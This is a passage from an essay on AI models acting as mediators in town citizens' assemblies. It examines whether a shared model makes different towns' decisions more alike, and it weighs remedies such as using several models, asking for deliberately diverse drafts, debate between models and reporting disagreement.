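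To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign many groups to one shared model, several different models, different human mediators or no mediator. They would then compare how much decisions vary between groups in each condition, as well as how the average decision changes. Including questions on which the groups clearly disagree at the start would help, since a shared mediator could do little to reduce variety where the groups already agree.

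### What voting and dissent can prevent

Participants who vote on drafts can reduce the mediator's influence. Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred statements revised after critiques, which is the best reason to think that *w* may be small in a well-designed process. But people can vote only on the drafts they see. When Zhang and colleagues took four answers from the same model in the usual way, the set contained an answer that put economic or physical security first 30 per cent of the time, and a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time, so a town that wanted a traditional answer would usually have had none to vote for.

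Writing dissent into the statement, which the Habermas Machine did fairly well, protects a minority within a town but may not preserve the differences between towns. Suppose 80 per cent of one town supports the tables and 20 per cent of another does. If both statements give the local minority a weight of 30 per cent instead of 20, each minority is better represented, but the gap between the two statements shrinks from 60 points to 40. Many people would accept that trade-off, so more similar statements are not always a sign of failure.

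Correction also takes effort. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for absent users. Users can edit anything an agent says for them, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Opinions were also more alike when agents wrote them from stored notes (similarity of 0.745) than after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and users who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views. Assembly members, who attend in person and have set aside a weekend, would surely correct more than absent users do, so the platform is a better guide to what happens if organisers let agents attend in members' place.

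Human mediators have defaults too, and a single mediator who worked for every town would cause the same problem. Variety usually survives because towns hire different people. Parisi and colleagues count it as an advantage that a fixed AI facilitator removes the differences between human facilitators. That is sensible in an experiment, but a country that used one for all its assemblies would lose the variety those differences bring. For the residents of any one town, a human mediator's peculiar bias may be just as bad as a model's shared one. But the human biases are easier to discover, because an observer can compare towns and notice which mediator gets unusual results, which is impossible if every town has the same mediator.

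Dialogue is meant to produce some convergence. A hundred towns that hear the same evidence about sleep may all decide to close terraces earlier, which is fine if the evidence persuaded them. One practical way to test the mediator's influence is to rerun some of the discussions with a different mediator and new groups from the same towns. If the decisions stay the same, the residents' reasons explain them better than the mediator does, unless both mediators steer groups toward the same decisions by default.

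### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to use models from several developers. Davey and colleagues found that switching between models closes about half of the gap in variety between one model and a set of people. This helps with wording and perhaps with arguments, but less with values, since the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues surveyed leaned the same way. On HABERMOLT, agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar as the platform's own agents did (0.747).

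Asking one model for deliberately different drafts may work better. Zhang and colleagues told models to write four responses that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share containing one that put security first rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Sets produced this way by a single model were more useful than ordinary answers from 21 models for teaching a model what different people prefer. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied metaphors by rewording the request. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A drafter could use the same technique before residents vote, although the drafts would reflect the model's own notion of diversity. Emine would still need to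 check whether any draft contained her point.

Some evidence supports drafting in each language instead of translating from English. The lean that Zhang and colleagues measured was weaker outside English, and native speakers in the Israeli-Palestinian project preferred statements written from Hebrew or Arabic instructions. But models still resemble one another in most languages. Lai found that asking the debaters for new arguments reduced repetition in all six languages but didn't close the gap between Chinese and English. Organisers have good reasons to draft in Turkish for Turkish speakers, but doing so probably won't make the model's contributions much more varied.

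Participants can check summaries, as the members in Esch did. The Indian writers' behaviour suggests that people will notice a wrong subject more readily than a phrase that has been made more generic, so a facilitator should ask "What did you say that is missing?" as well as "Is this correct?" Zaghouani proposes giving each participant three formal challenges per round, and up to two more if few others share their view. Nobody has tested whether these challenges would preserve differences between groups, but they would at least leave a record of residents' objections. If the same objection came from many towns, it would point to a fault in the model.

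Debate between models is better at correcting mistakes than at preserving variety. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, gave seven small models about 2,600 stories and asked whether the behaviour in each fitted the etiquette of one of 75 countries. Pairs of models exchanged feedback and then answered, and a larger model settled any remaining disagreement. Debate usually improved accuracy and made it more even across cultures. One of the stronger pairs reached 79.7 per cent accuracy this way, but the larger model scored 79.2 per cent on its own. Including the relevant rule of etiquette in the prompt helped far more than debate did.

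The etiquette questions in the test had correct answers, and each debate ended in a single verdict. A verdict is useful for checking whether a draft would offend Turkish readers, but much less so for deciding whether a town should value quiet over company. Forcing the models to agree on that could make towns' statements more alike. Zaghouani also cites a test in which choosing the best of several independent answers far outperformed the best method of deliberation between models.

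Another option is to let the model guide the discussion and leave the drafting to people. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested such a facilitator with groups of three strangers and presents it as an alternative to having groups approve model-drafted statements. The task had a correct answer, and the paper leaves open whether facilitation would help when there isn't one. Leaving the drafting to people would keep the model's phrasing out of the final text, but the charity experiment shows that a facilitator's summaries and questions can still affect the decision.

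Reporting disagreement as a result has the least direct evidence behind it, but depends least on the model being neutral. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a single statement and found that the statements that best represented the participating agents were vague, while the most specific one, which a policymaker could more easily have used, represented them less well. Other models did the judging, and the comparison covered only ten discussions, but the conflict is familiar from ordinary committees. A report can partly avoid this trade-off if it doesn't have to be a single statement. It could record that 58 per cent of a town wanted the tables until eleven, that 42 per cent did not, and that there was no agreement on who should have been asked, with a few quotes from residents under each position.

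Publishing the votes would also help detect homogenisation. If residents vote privately before the mediator speaks, an organiser can compare the spread of those first votes across a hundred towns with the spread of the final decisions. A large fall in the spread would show where to rerun the discussion with a different mediator or with none. It would not prove that the model caused the fall, since residents may have persuaded one another.
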